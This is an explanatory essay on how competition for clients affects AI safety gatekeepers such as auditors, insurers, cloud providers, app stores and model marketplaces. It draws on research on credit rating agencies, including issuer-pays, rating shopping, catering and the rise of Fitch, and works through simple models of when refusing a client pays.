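# Competition for clients and AI safety gatekeepers: auditors, insurers, cloud providers, app stores and model marketplaces

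## What a gatekeeper is, and who pays it

In law and economics, a gatekeeper is a private intermediary that can prevent harm by refusing the approval, insurance or service another firm needs. The standard example is an accountant who refuses to sign a company's accounts. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) deal with several gatekeepers. Auditors examine their safety controls, insurers cover their liabilities, and cloud providers rent them computing power. App stores and model marketplaces (sites that host AI models for others to download or run) distribute their products. Any of these firms might keep a risky system off the market by turning it away, but it would lose business by doing so.

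Suppose an auditor examines the controls that should stop a developer's model from helping people write malicious software, and finds them inadequate. The auditor can say so in its report. But the developer chose the auditor and pays its fee, and next year the developer can hire another one. The auditor knows this while drafting the report, and so do the rival firms that would like the work. Nobody has to be corrupt for the pressure to exist. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, counts it among the well-known weaknesses of the whole approach: gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor. ("Client" means the firm under scrutiny, whether or not it pays. "Screening" means the checks a gatekeeper makes before it accepts, approves or keeps a client.)

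### Refusal and reputation

The legal theory goes back to Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), which asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. Kraakman's examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman describes gatekeepers as private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer.

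Requiring gatekeepers to refuse to help wrongdoers makes sense only under four conditions set out by Kraakman, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes in full. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must not be enough to deter it. Second, private incentives to refuse must be missing or inadequate. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also weighed the friction that such duties create between gatekeepers and innocent third parties.

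Kraakman was making the case for a legal duty, but the condition about market alternatives also applies to voluntary refusals. Even an auditor who finds a problem and refuses to give a clean report prevents nothing if the developer gets one from another firm. Competition makes gatekeepers less willing to refuse, because clients with more alternatives can more readily threaten to leave. It also makes refusals less effective, because a refused client can more easily find a replacement.

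Kraakman also distinguished the roles gatekeepers can play. In Zittrain's simplified version, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns away parties who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client through a long, close relationship. An app store that checks submissions against a list of banned uses is mostly a bouncer. An auditor who spends months inside a developer is closer to a chaperone. A chaperone learns far more about the client than a bouncer does, but may also come to depend on it more.

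The usual explanation for why a gatekeeper would refuse a client when no law requires it is reputation. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) distinguishes a narrow sense of "gatekeeper", someone with a veto, from a broader one, a repeat player who vouches to investors for a company that has more reason to deceive them than the gatekeeper does. The repeat player in effect pledges a reputation built over decades and many clients, so investors who could not check the company's figures themselves can rely on its word. On this reasoning, Judge Frank Easterbrook concluded in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, a 1990 American case, that it would be irrational for accountants to join a client's fraud. A gatekeeper's reputational value is the future profit it would lose if it became known for lax screening. Under this theory, a gatekeeper should refuse a client when that value, weighted by the chance of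 exposure, exceeds what the client is worth.

Coffee doubts that this still describes auditors. Auditors serve investors, but management hires them and may prefer a deferential, even cursory, review. If investors cannot tell a good audit from a mediocre one, an audit firm gains little from rigour and competes by charging less and accommodating management. Coffee argued in *Understanding Enron* that during the 1990s the expected liability costs of going along with managers' misbehaviour fell while the expected benefits rose, so auditors and other professionals had less reason to object.

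The reputational account is even less convincing for young markets. According to *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), critics expect it to fail when outsiders cannot reliably observe a gatekeeper's failures afterwards, when one client's fees outweigh the gatekeeper's wider stake in its reputation, or when the firm is near the end of its life and has little future business to protect. Langenbucher also notes that the specialist firms now entering AI compliance work lack the reputational capital of the big accounting firms. A start-up with few past clients has less reputation to lose, though it may have more reason to build one.

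### Opinions, capital and access

Writers on gatekeepers have never agreed how far the word stretches. Langenbucher applies "AI-gatekeepers" only to private actors who offer compliance monitoring to providers or users of AI, which covers auditors and leaves out app stores. At the other extreme, Langenbucher cites a definition by the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani that takes in anyone who sells a product or service that clients need in order to enter a market or engage in an activity. Hamdani's examples run from internet service providers to shops that sell radar detectors. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes something similar already at work in regulation, where firms must write inspection rights into their contracts with third parties and pressure or punish those who break the rules. The wide sense is the useful one for AI, because a cloud provider can stop a developer as surely as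 an auditor can. (European Union digital-markets law uses "gatekeeper" for something else, namely a platform with great weight in the internal market, as the National Law Review explained when the rules were still a proposal.)

The five AI intermediaries differ most in what they sell. Auditors sell an opinion. If it is wrong, other people bear most of the immediate harm. The auditor suffers later, in court or through its reputation, if anyone finds out about the error.

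Insurers stake their own capital, so an insurer that accepts a reckless client pays when a covered loss occurs, whatever happens to its reputation. In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) wanted to move the debate away from reputation and towards arrangements under which gatekeepers "would behave more like insurers than reputational intermediaries".

Cloud providers, app stores and model marketplaces sell access. A developer who rents computing power wants the machines and has no use for the provider's judgement of its safety practices. Screening therefore adds a cost to a product the client would buy without it. But the client needs access to operate, so being refused it matters more than being refused an auditor's favourable signal.

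In the usual commercial arrangement, the five compare as follows.

| Gatekeeper | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Who relies on it | What refusal costs it | Where a refused client can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor (opinion) | The developer | The developer | Customers, investors, regulators | The fee and later engagements | Another auditor, or no audit if no law demands one |
| Insurer (capital) | The client, often through a broker | The client, in premiums | The client, and partners who insist on cover | The premium, less the claims it avoids | Another insurer, or no cover |
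| Cloud provider (access) | The developer | The developer, by usage or contract | The developer, for computing; the public, for restraint | A contract that may run for years | A rival cloud, or its own data centre |
| App store (access) | The app maker, from the few stores its users have | The app maker, in fees and commission | People who install apps | Its share of one app's sales | Another store, or the web |
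| Model marketplace (access) | The model's publisher | Often business users, with free hosting for publishers | People who download or run models | Traffic and usage fees | Another host, or the publisher's own site |

The auditor is in the most awkward position of the five because it is chosen and paid by the firm it judges, not by the people who rely on its opinion. An app store should face less pressure from any one client, because it gives up little by refusing a single small app and the app's maker may have few other ways to reach the same phones.

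### How the client came to pay

In a client-pays arrangement, the party being judged pays the judge. The best-documented case is credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower issues the bond, so the arrangement is called issuer-pays in that industry.

Rating agencies originally charged investors. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) traces public bond ratings to 1909, when John Moody published a manual grading American railroad bonds and sold it to investors. His competitors did the same. In 1936, federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative, and insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. Issuers now needed a good grade to sell to some of the largest buyers in the market, which made ratings at least as important to them as to investors.

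In the late 1960s and early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers. Standard & Poor's (S&P) started with municipal bonds in 1968. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) says that Moody's switched for corporate bonds in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. White says that nobody has thoroughly explored the reasons, but finds two likely. High-speed photocopiers were spreading, and the agencies may have feared that investors would copy the manuals instead of buying them. They may also have realized that issuers now needed ratings badly enough to pay for them.

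The photocopier explanation suggests that simply reversing the change would be difficult, because information that one investor buys and a hundred others copy is hard to finance. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows in a formal model that having investors pay is efficient if the agency can overcome this free-rider problem, but otherwise produces too little rating. A safety auditor that tried to fund itself through public subscriptions would face the same problem.

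In 1968 a *New York Times* reporter asked an S&P vice president whether the new fees might create a conflict of interest, and he said they would not. White describes the danger that an issuer could threaten to take its business to another agency unless it got the grade it wanted. An agency could also pressure an issuer who declined to pay by hinting at an unfavourable unsolicited rating. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, the Securities and Exchange Commission feared in 1975 that a "bogus" firm might promise top grades to any company that rewarded it. The Commission responded by designating Moody's, S&P and Fitch as the agencies whose ratings would count for its rules.

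The two big agencies, Moody's and S&P, switched to charging issuers four years apart, so Jiang and colleagues could compare their grades on the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its grades rose until they matched Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the issuer's interest cost by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. S&P's grades rose only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade or probably paid higher fees.

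The higher grades could reflect either leniency bought with fees or better information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid agencies, after they adopted issuer-pays, which supports the second explanation. The concentration of the rise among high-fee bonds fits a conflict of interest more naturally, although issuers with the most at stake might also have been the most willing to share information.

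The 1974 switch caused no scandal for a long time. White finds no noticeable incident in the 1980s or 1990s of an agency giving way to an issuer's pressure, and the agencies had a reputation as "tough guys". A drift of a fifth of a category would probably not have made news. Still, the record suggests that client-pays creates pressure whose effect depends on other factors, including how easily the client can go elsewhere.

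### Shopping, catering and displacement

Clients and gatekeepers can respond to that pressure in different ways, and it helps to have separate words for them.

Shopping is a client's search among gatekeepers for the most favourable verdict, as when a developer gets draft opinions from three auditors and publishes only the best one. It can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest and none lowers its standards. If three careful auditors independently judge a borderline system, and each has a one in three chance of passing it, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. A developer that consults all three will therefore usually get a clean report for a system that most auditors would fail.

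A gatekeeper caters when it loosens its own standard to win or keep clients. For example, an auditor might drop a demanding test after learning that a rival does not require it. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found catering in the ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. Agencies raised their ratings beyond what their own models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. Making clients publish every opinion they obtain would expose shopping, but it would do much less about catering, because all the opinions may already be too lenient.

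Displacement is the share of refused clients who obtain the same service elsewhere. If a cloud provider turns away ten developers and seven rent equivalent machines from its rivals, displacement is 70%. The provider loses all ten as customers but keeps only three of them from getting the service.

Displacement is hard to measure because clients seldom disclose that they were refused. *Auditors are Known by the Companies They Keep*, by Cook, Johnstone and colleagues, provides the nearest evidence, using 1.2 million employment records from American broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities. Broker-dealers that share an auditor have very similar records of misconduct by their financial advisers, and misconduct is about half as important as client size in explaining which auditor a firm has. We would expect this pattern if strict auditors refused troublesome clients and tolerant ones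 accepted them. But it shows only which auditors the clients ended up with, not how many clients had been refused.

Specialists on credit ratings disagree about whether competition for clients erodes screening. White wants the big agencies to face more competition from smaller firms with new methods. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a model in which two competing agencies serve investors worse than a monopoly would, because issuers shop between them. Much of the disagreement depends on who does the choosing. In the model, issuers pick among the ratings. White's proposal would let banks and other bond buyers choose their own advisers, and it works only if they can tell which advisers are reliable. For AI safety, the equivalent buyers would be the customers, investors and members of the public who bear the risk, and at present they rarely choose the gatekeeper.

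## Working out when refusing a client pays

On the reputational theory, a gatekeeper refuses a client when the reputation it would risk by approving outweighs what the client is worth. A simple condition adds the damages the gatekeeper might have to pay and the chance that a refused client stays after all. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature, and the numbers are invented. A gatekeeper that thinks a client's system is unsafe refuses when

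q(D + V) > sF

The left side is the expected cost of approving, where q is the chance that approval leads to harm traced to the gatekeeper, D is the damages the gatekeeper would pay, and V is the value of its reputation. The right side is the expected cost of refusing, where s is the chance that a refused client leaves rather than fixing the problem and coming back, and F is the value of that client's business.

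Suppose the client is worth $2 million, q is 2% and damages would be $5 million. With one rival in the market, the client has few alternatives, so s is 0.1, and the gatekeeper's reputation, V, is worth $100 million. Approving costs the gatekeeper 2% of $105 million on average, or $2.1 million. Refusing costs 10% of $2 million, or $0.2 million, so it refuses. With many rivals, s rises to 0.8 and V falls to $20 million, because the same clients are spread over more firms. Approving then costs $0.5 million and refusing costs $1.6 million, so the gatekeeper approves, even though the system is exactly as dangerous as before.

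| Situation | q | D + V | s | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 2% | $105m | 0.1 | $2.1m | $0.2m | Refuse |
| Clients leave more readily, same reputation | 2% | $105m | 0.8 | $2.1m | $1.6m | Refuse |
| Smaller reputation, clients stay put | 2% | $25m | 0.1 | $0.5m | $0.2m | Refuse |
| Many rivals | 2% | $25m | 0.8 | $0.5m | $1.6m | Approve |
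| Many rivals, clients assigned | 2% | $25m | 0 | $0.5m | $0 | Refuse |
| Many rivals, better checks | 10% | $25m | 0.8 | $2.5m | $1.6m | Refuse |

In this example, neither effect of competition is enough on its own to make the gatekeeper approve. A gatekeeper with a large reputation can refuse even if it loses the client, and one with a small reputation can still refuse a client who has nowhere else to go. But in the second row, the gatekeeper would approve if the client were worth $3 million instead of $2 million.

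The last two rows show two possible fixes. If someone else assigns clients to gatekeepers, a refused client cannot leave, so refusing costs the gatekeeper nothing. But then even a tiny risk is enough to justify a refusal. Because the condition leaves out the good a system might do, the gatekeeper may turn away some systems it should accept.

The other repair is to raise q, which has to exceed 6.4% before the gatekeeper with many rivals refuses. q can rise without any increase in danger. For example, a q of 2% could be a 10% chance of harm multiplied by a 20% chance that anyone traces it to the gatekeeper. If investigators traced every harm, q would rise to 10%. Back-checks, in which an independent person repeats part of the work, can have a similar effect by exposing a bad approval before anyone is hurt. The gatekeeper would then lose its reputation but pay no damages. Even if back-checks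 accounted for all eight extra percentage points, approving would cost $2.1 million, which is still more than refusing would.

### What a reputation is worth

V is a stream of future profits. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how large such a stream must be to keep a seller honest. In their model, no courts enforce promises about quality, so buyers can punish a cheat only by refusing to buy again. They also assumed that a cheated buyer tells all the others immediately and at no cost, which makes reputation a stronger deterrent.

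Even so, sellers cheat at the perfectly competitive price. That price just covers the cost of good quality, so an honest seller has no future profit to lose, while one who sells poor goods as good ones gains for one period. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality. Good quality survives if the price is far enough above cost that V, the present value of the profits a cheating seller would lose, exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. At a discount rate of 5%, a V of $100 million means profits of $5 million a year, and a V of $20 million means $1 million a year.

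When competition squeezes gatekeepers' margins, the disputed client also becomes worth less, so thinner margins alone need not weaken gatekeepers. Suppose V had fallen from $100 million to $20 million because every client had become a fifth as profitable. F would then have fallen to $0.4 million, and the gatekeeper with many rivals would refuse, because refusing would cost only $0.32 million, against $0.5 million for approving. The two-period version of Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings gives a similar result. The reputation at stake there is the second period's profit. Competition shrinks that profit and the immediate gain from lying in the same proportion, so two agencies lie under exactly the same condition as one.

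The cheating firm in Klein and Leffler's model gains differently, by saving on production costs, and it still makes that saving when margins disappear. Thin margins may therefore reduce a gatekeeper's effort in testing more than its willingness to turn a client away.

Reputation also matters less when clients need a stamp of approval more than the judgement behind it. *Credit rating industry*, a survey of the theory by Jeon and Lovo (2013), contrasts the reputational account with Partnoy's view that agencies sell "regulatory licenses". If the rules favour bonds with a good grade from a recognised agency, issuers will pay for the grade even if nobody trusts it. Agencies then sell much the same product, and leniency can attract customers. Jeon and Lovo think both accounts contain some truth, and note that the major agencies remained very powerful after losing their reputations in the financial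 crisis. A law that required AI developers to obtain an audit, but set no standard for it, could create the same kind of market.

Even where reputation has value, a gatekeeper may choose to sacrifice it. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) show in a model that concern for reputation is enough to discipline a rating agency only while a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings. The agency can go through cycles of building a reputation with accurate ratings and then exploiting it by selling inflated ones.

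A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency with the best reputation can profit most from misusing it. The model also suggests that an accounting firm with thousands of ordinary clients has more reason to be careful when auditing an AI developer than a specialist that audits only AI developers, but only if a failed AI audit would damage the firm's reputation in its other work.

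A gatekeeper's concern for its reputation may not make it accurate, as a column on the economics site VoxEU argued about rating agencies. An auditor whose tests contradict the general opinion of a respected developer might find it safer to go along with that opinion.

### Whose departure hurts

Competition can also make reputation more powerful, because customers who lose faith in a seller can punish it only if they can switch to another. Hörner, in *Reputation and Competition*, starts with a monopolist that always works hard. Over time its customers become convinced that it is a good firm and blame any failure on bad luck. The firm then loses almost nothing by failing, so it starts to slack.

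Rivals change this, because a disappointed customer only has to decide whether another firm looks better, not whether the current one is good. In the equilibrium Hörner concentrates on, customers leave after one bad experience, so only firms that have never failed keep their customers. The fear of losing customers keeps good firms working hard, but these departures also drive out good firms that were merely unlucky.

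In the refusal condition, V (the reputational value at stake) may be very small for a monopolist, because people who distrust it must use it anyway. V could rise when a first rival appears and fall as more arrive, so the worked example starts with one rival.

In Hörner's model, the customers who leave are the ones who received poor quality. Gatekeepers paid by their clients differ because other people rely on their judgments, as Becker and Milbourn (2009) recognise in *Reputation and competition* when they set Hörner's theory against Klein and Leffler's. Investors rely on credit ratings but issuers buy them, so investors can discipline an agency only indirectly, by ignoring its ratings until issuers see no point in buying them. Similarly, a developer will drop a discredited auditor once the developer's customers stop believing the auditor's reports, but until then it may well prefer a lenient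 auditor. Competition makes it easier for both clients and those who rely on the gatekeeper to leave, and its effect on screening depends on which group the gatekeeper is more afraid of losing.

Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, model two opposing effects of competition on rating agencies' honesty. An agency with a better reputation can convince investors to finance projects that its rival's approval could not, so it attracts more business. This gives each agency a reason to be honest, which Camanho and colleagues call the disciplining effect. But the agencies also divide the market, so each has less future income to lose if it damages its reputation. When they solved the model numerically, this market-sharing effect was usually stronger, and two agencies inflated ratings more than one did. Each issuer in the model can approach only one agency, so the result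 does not depend on issuers shopping for ratings.

Competition disciplined the two agencies most when they had similar reputations, because a small slip could then lose either one a lot of business. The effect was weak when one agency dominated. Competition might therefore discipline AI auditors less in a market with one famous firm and many little-known ones than in a market with two well-known firms.

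### Shopping among honest judges

The refusal condition concerns whether a gatekeeper is willing to say no. As the example of the three careful auditors showed, a client can get an unsafe system approved by shopping around even when every gatekeeper is willing to refuse, and the chance of approval grows with the number consulted. If each gatekeeper mistakenly passes an unsafe system 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n gatekeepers passes it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20% with one gatekeeper, 49% with three and 67% with five.

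Someone who sees only the favourable report may overestimate the chance that the system is safe. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and each judge independently passes 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If the developer consulted one judge, a system that passes has an 80% chance of being safe. If it consulted five and published the best result, the chance is only about 60%. A reader who knows about the other four judges can correct for them, but one who takes the report at face value will still believe 80%.

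The economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this kind of shopping to explain why inflated ratings became a problem only long after issuers began paying for ratings in the 1970s. They argued that the assets had become more complex. In their account, each agency issues an unbiased forecast. Forecasts for a simple asset are close together, so the issuer gains little by choosing among them, but forecasts for a complex asset vary more, and the most favourable one can be far too optimistic.

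The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. If an unsafe system were so easy to judge that each auditor passed it only 2% of the time, a client that consulted five auditors would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one pass, compared with 67% in the harder case. Safety auditing probably resembles the harder case for now, because auditors have to judge how a system will behave in untested situations.

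These figures assume that the judges make independent mistakes. If they all used the same test and made the same mistakes, the chance of a pass would stay at 20% however many the developer consulted. If they all reached the same verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be 34% with three judges and 44% with five. A shared test reduces the reward for shopping, but it also makes a second opinion less useful. If a rule required three judges to approve a system unanimously, an unsafe one would get through 0.8% of the time with independent judges and 20% of the time with identical ones.

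If developers had to disclose failed audits, someone who saw one pass and four failures would, on the earlier assumptions, put the chance that the system is safe below 2%. But a disclosure rule covers only verdicts that auditors have issued. Jeon and Lovo quote Coffee's testimony that rating agencies charged one fee to explain their model and indicate the likely rating, and a second to issue it. An issuer who disliked the forecast could stop there and would have no bad rating to disclose. An AI developer could similarly ask auditors for their likely verdict before signing a contract.

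How much harm this does depends on who believes the published verdict. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. The agency sets a fee, examines the investment and proposes a rating, and the issuer decides whether to buy it. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one. It inflates ratings when the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. This is the refusal condition with s equal to 1 and no damages.

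Issuers will pay a higher fee for a good rating when investors are trusting, and the higher fee tempts the agency to inflate ratings. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and an agency is less likely to be caught. They also expect more inflated ratings for issuers who bring large or repeated business. AI customers who look for an "independently audited" label without reading the report would be in the same position as the trusting investors.

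Paying the agency before it reaches a verdict removes the immediate reward for inflating ratings, but the issuer can still suppress bad results. In the model, upfront payment combined with compulsory disclosure solves both problems. However, an agency that is paid regardless of its verdict may have less reason to spend money on accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues also want someone to oversee its methods. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract would still have a reason to please the client, which a two-period model with a single fee per rating does not fully capture.

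### Refusals that only move the client

For gatekeepers that sell access, displacement reduces the good that a refusal does:

harm prevented = expected harm × (1 − displacement)

If a client's system would cause $50 million of expected harm and displacement is 70%, refusing the client prevents $15 million of it. At 95% displacement, refusing prevents $2.5 million. The gatekeeper's own loss may be the same in both cases, because it depends on whether the client leaves, while the public benefit depends on whether the client finds a replacement. If the same model is running on a rival's machines a week later, the provider has lost the contract and prevented almost no harm.

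Displacement can be high even when rivals are fairly strict. Suppose four other providers would each refuse the client 80% of the time, independently. A client that tries them all has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of finding a host. This is the same shopping problem as before, but for computing power instead of a favourable opinion. If a common minimum standard led all five providers to refuse the same client, displacement among them would fall to zero, though the client might still build its own data centre.

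The formula also assumes that the system is equally dangerous whichever provider hosts it. If the new provider monitors its customers less closely, so that expected harm is a fifth higher there, then refusing a client with 90% displacement increases total expected harm by 8%. The formula can also understate the benefit of refusing, because it leaves out any delay. A client that needs six months to find a new host does no harm through that service in the meantime.

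### When competition helps

Competition should improve screening when the people who rely on a verdict choose who gives it and soon learn whether it was right. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Hong and Kacperczyk that found stock analysts were less biased when there was more competition. The people who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, and an earnings forecast can usually be checked within a year. A bond rating may take ten or twenty years to prove wrong. Some AI failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, could expose a careless auditor quickly, but an auditor who underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe could keep a good reputation for years.

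It also matters whether clients see the result before they buy. *Financial Reporting and Credit Ratings* (Lee and Schantl, 2018) contrasts ratings with an earlier model by Lizzeri, in which the client must buy a certificate before knowing the result. In that model, a monopoly certifier reveals little and takes all the gains, whereas competing certifiers may reveal everything they know for a minimal fee. When clients can see the result before buying, competition lets them shop for a favorable rating.

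In Lee and Schantl's model, competition also lowers rating fees, so a firm keeps more of the profit from a favourable rating and has more reason to falsify the accounts it shows investors and agencies. An AI developer that supplies its auditor with test results would be similarly tempted to falsify them, and even a strict auditor could then reach the wrong verdict.

The effect of competition also depends on who enters the market and whom they challenge. *Credit rating and competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2022), the later version of their model, found that a new agency increases welfare if it arrives with a high reputation and reduces it if its reputation is low. Experience is at least consistent with entrants differing. S&P applied stricter standards than the incumbent when it began rating insurers, whereas Fitch's expansion in corporate bonds coincided with more generous ratings. Bolton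 and colleagues find that two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates, even if issuers do some shopping for ratings. In their model, this occurs only when few investors are trusting and a second rating adds little information, which keeps fees low and so reduces the temptation to inflate.

Companies that sell access will struggle to meet these conditions, because the developers they would screen are also the customers they compete for. Competition among cloud providers should give developers lower prices and faster machines, but it will lead to better screening for the public only if other customers, investors or regulators penalize providers for accepting clients they should have refused.

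## What competition did to credit ratings

In economic theory, a new rival can make a gatekeeper either stricter or more lenient. Credit ratings provide some of the best evidence of what happens in practice, because agencies issue thousands of comparable grades that researchers can check against later defaults.

Much of this evidence comes from the rise of Fitch, which for decades was far smaller than Moody's and S&P. New managers recapitalised it in 1989, and it merged with a British agency, IBCA, in 1997 and bought two more competitors in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. But its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea, truck and pipeline transport.

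*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used this unevenness to test whether competition loosens standards. If it does, Moody's and S&P should have become more generous in real estate than in transport over the same years. The paper compared 24 industries from 1995 to 2006, controlling for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

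### Higher grades that meant less

The two incumbents gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn also controlled for each firm's finances and permanent characteristics, the figure fell to about one in nine and was only marginally significant. For individual bonds, their basic estimate was one in 17. The effect was larger for heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

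Becker and Milbourn also tested how informative the ratings were, since higher grades would do little harm if every reader knew how much to discount them. Investors demand higher yields on riskier bonds, so informative ratings should track yields closely. This relationship was about a third weaker where Fitch had a high market share (the 75th percentile) than where it had a low one (the 25th).

The third test was whether ratings predicted default. Firms that S&P rated "speculative grade" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated "investment grade", the safer category, where Fitch's share was 13%, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was 31%. Those figures come from a comparison without controls, but after Becker and Milbourn allowed for firms' accounts, industry and year, the predictive power of ratings still fell by almost two-thirds. However, the data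 contained fewer than 200 defaults, and the result was only marginally significant in the most demanding version of the test.

Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable American corporate bonds and publish the rating even if the issuer refuses to pay. A disappointed company could add a Fitch rating, but it could not suppress the other two. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits that had made the incumbents careful. They accuse the agencies of compromising quality at the margin, not of deliberate deception.

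### Whether Fitch was the cause

Becker and Milbourn found little sign of two other explanations, that Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway or in those where default was hard to predict. Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's borrowing, its profitability or the number of ratings issued in it. Company accounts also predicted default just as well where Fitch had a large share, so firms in those industries were probably no harder to judge. The bonds that Fitch rated tended to have lower grades from the incumbents, which would hide an upward effect of competition on ratings rather than create one.

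They also used an instrument, which is a substitute for the suspected cause that the outcome could not have influenced. For each industry, they drew a straight line from Fitch's share in 1995 to about 35%, the median share in 2006. Fitch's predicted gain was therefore 25 percentage points in an industry where it started at 10%, but only five where it started at 30%. They measured how ratings changed with the part of Fitch's growth that these lines predicted. A boom in one industry in 2003 could not have changed a line drawn from Fitch's 1995 share, so it could not create a false link between Fitch's growth and ratings by attracting Fitch to that industry.

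Estimates using the instrument were much larger than those from the ordinary comparison, but they varied widely with the choice of controls, and one was not statistically significant. Becker and Milbourn treat them as support for the direction of the effect and advise against relying on their size.

This kind of instrument does not rule out slow changes that differ between industries. Suppose the industries where Fitch was weak in 1995 were also becoming safer in ways that company accounts did not show. Their ratings would have risen along with Fitch's predicted share even if competition had no effect.

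Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, using the same measure of competition, Fitch's market share. After controlling for unobserved industry effects, they found no relation between that share and the level of ratings, and concluded that competition had not inflated ratings.

This leaves the claim about higher grades in doubt, especially since the original effect was modest. The evidence on yields and defaults is less doubtful, because Bae and colleagues' main finding is about the level of ratings, not how informative they were. But this evidence comes from the same industries and years, so hidden industry changes could have distorted it too.

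Evidence from other countries supports Becker and Milbourn on the direction of the effect. *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) examines S&P's ratings of companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016 and finds that they became stricter after S&P's regional market share grew. The paper's most convincing test comes from Japan. In 2007 American regulators officially recognised a local competitor, the Japan Credit Rating Agency, under a law passed the year before. The global agencies' ratings of Japanese companies then became more generous relative to their ratings of other companies in the region. The regulators' decision had nothing to do with how strictly the global agencies were rating Japanese companies, so the test avoids the main objection to the Fitch study, although it relies on a single event on the eve of a financial crisis.

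Hung and colleagues also found that ratings had become stricter overall. By 2016, S&P rated American companies 2.6 steps lower than it would have rated similar companies in 1994. Competition may therefore have slowed this tightening rather than inflated ratings overall. Default rates had not risen, so the tightening was not clearly an improvement. Companies rated lower than their finances predicted later borrowed less, so a dominant gatekeeper can also do harm by being too harsh.

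### Matching the laxer rival

The agencies made far worse mistakes in structured finance, the market for securities such as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling debts and dividing the claims on them into layers called tranches. The safest tranches usually received AAA, the highest grade. The bank chose which agencies would rate the deal, and it could stop an agency from publishing an unwanted rating because it controlled the information about the pool.

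Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted, so Moody's lost the fee without preventing the ratings.

Griffin and colleagues found a way to tell shopping from catering in this market. If the agencies kept to their standards and banks only picked the best ratings, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than one rated AAA by only one of them. Investors seem to have believed this, because they accepted lower yields on tranches with two ratings. But across 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one, which shopping alone cannot explain.

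For 716 of the deals, Griffin and colleagues also had the assumptions each agency used in its model. The agencies' estimates of default probability for the same deal differed by 30% on average, yet they nearly always published the same grade. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P approved a tranche about 7% larger than its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's approved a tranche 3.5% larger than its own model supported.

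Larger upward adjustments predicted more downgrades later. If the agencies had made these adjustments because they knew something that the models left out, the deals with large adjustments should have performed well. When one agency had originally judged the pool to be riskier than the other did, it also downgraded the deal more. The original disagreements apparently contained useful information, which the agencies discarded when they matched each other's grades.

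Issuers probably shopped for ratings as well. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), found that structured-finance tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that issuers had picked the most favourable agency. But more than 80% of the tranches they studied had two or three ratings, which left issuers less room to shop. Shopping and catering are also connected, because an agency has a reason to cater to its clients only if they can shop.

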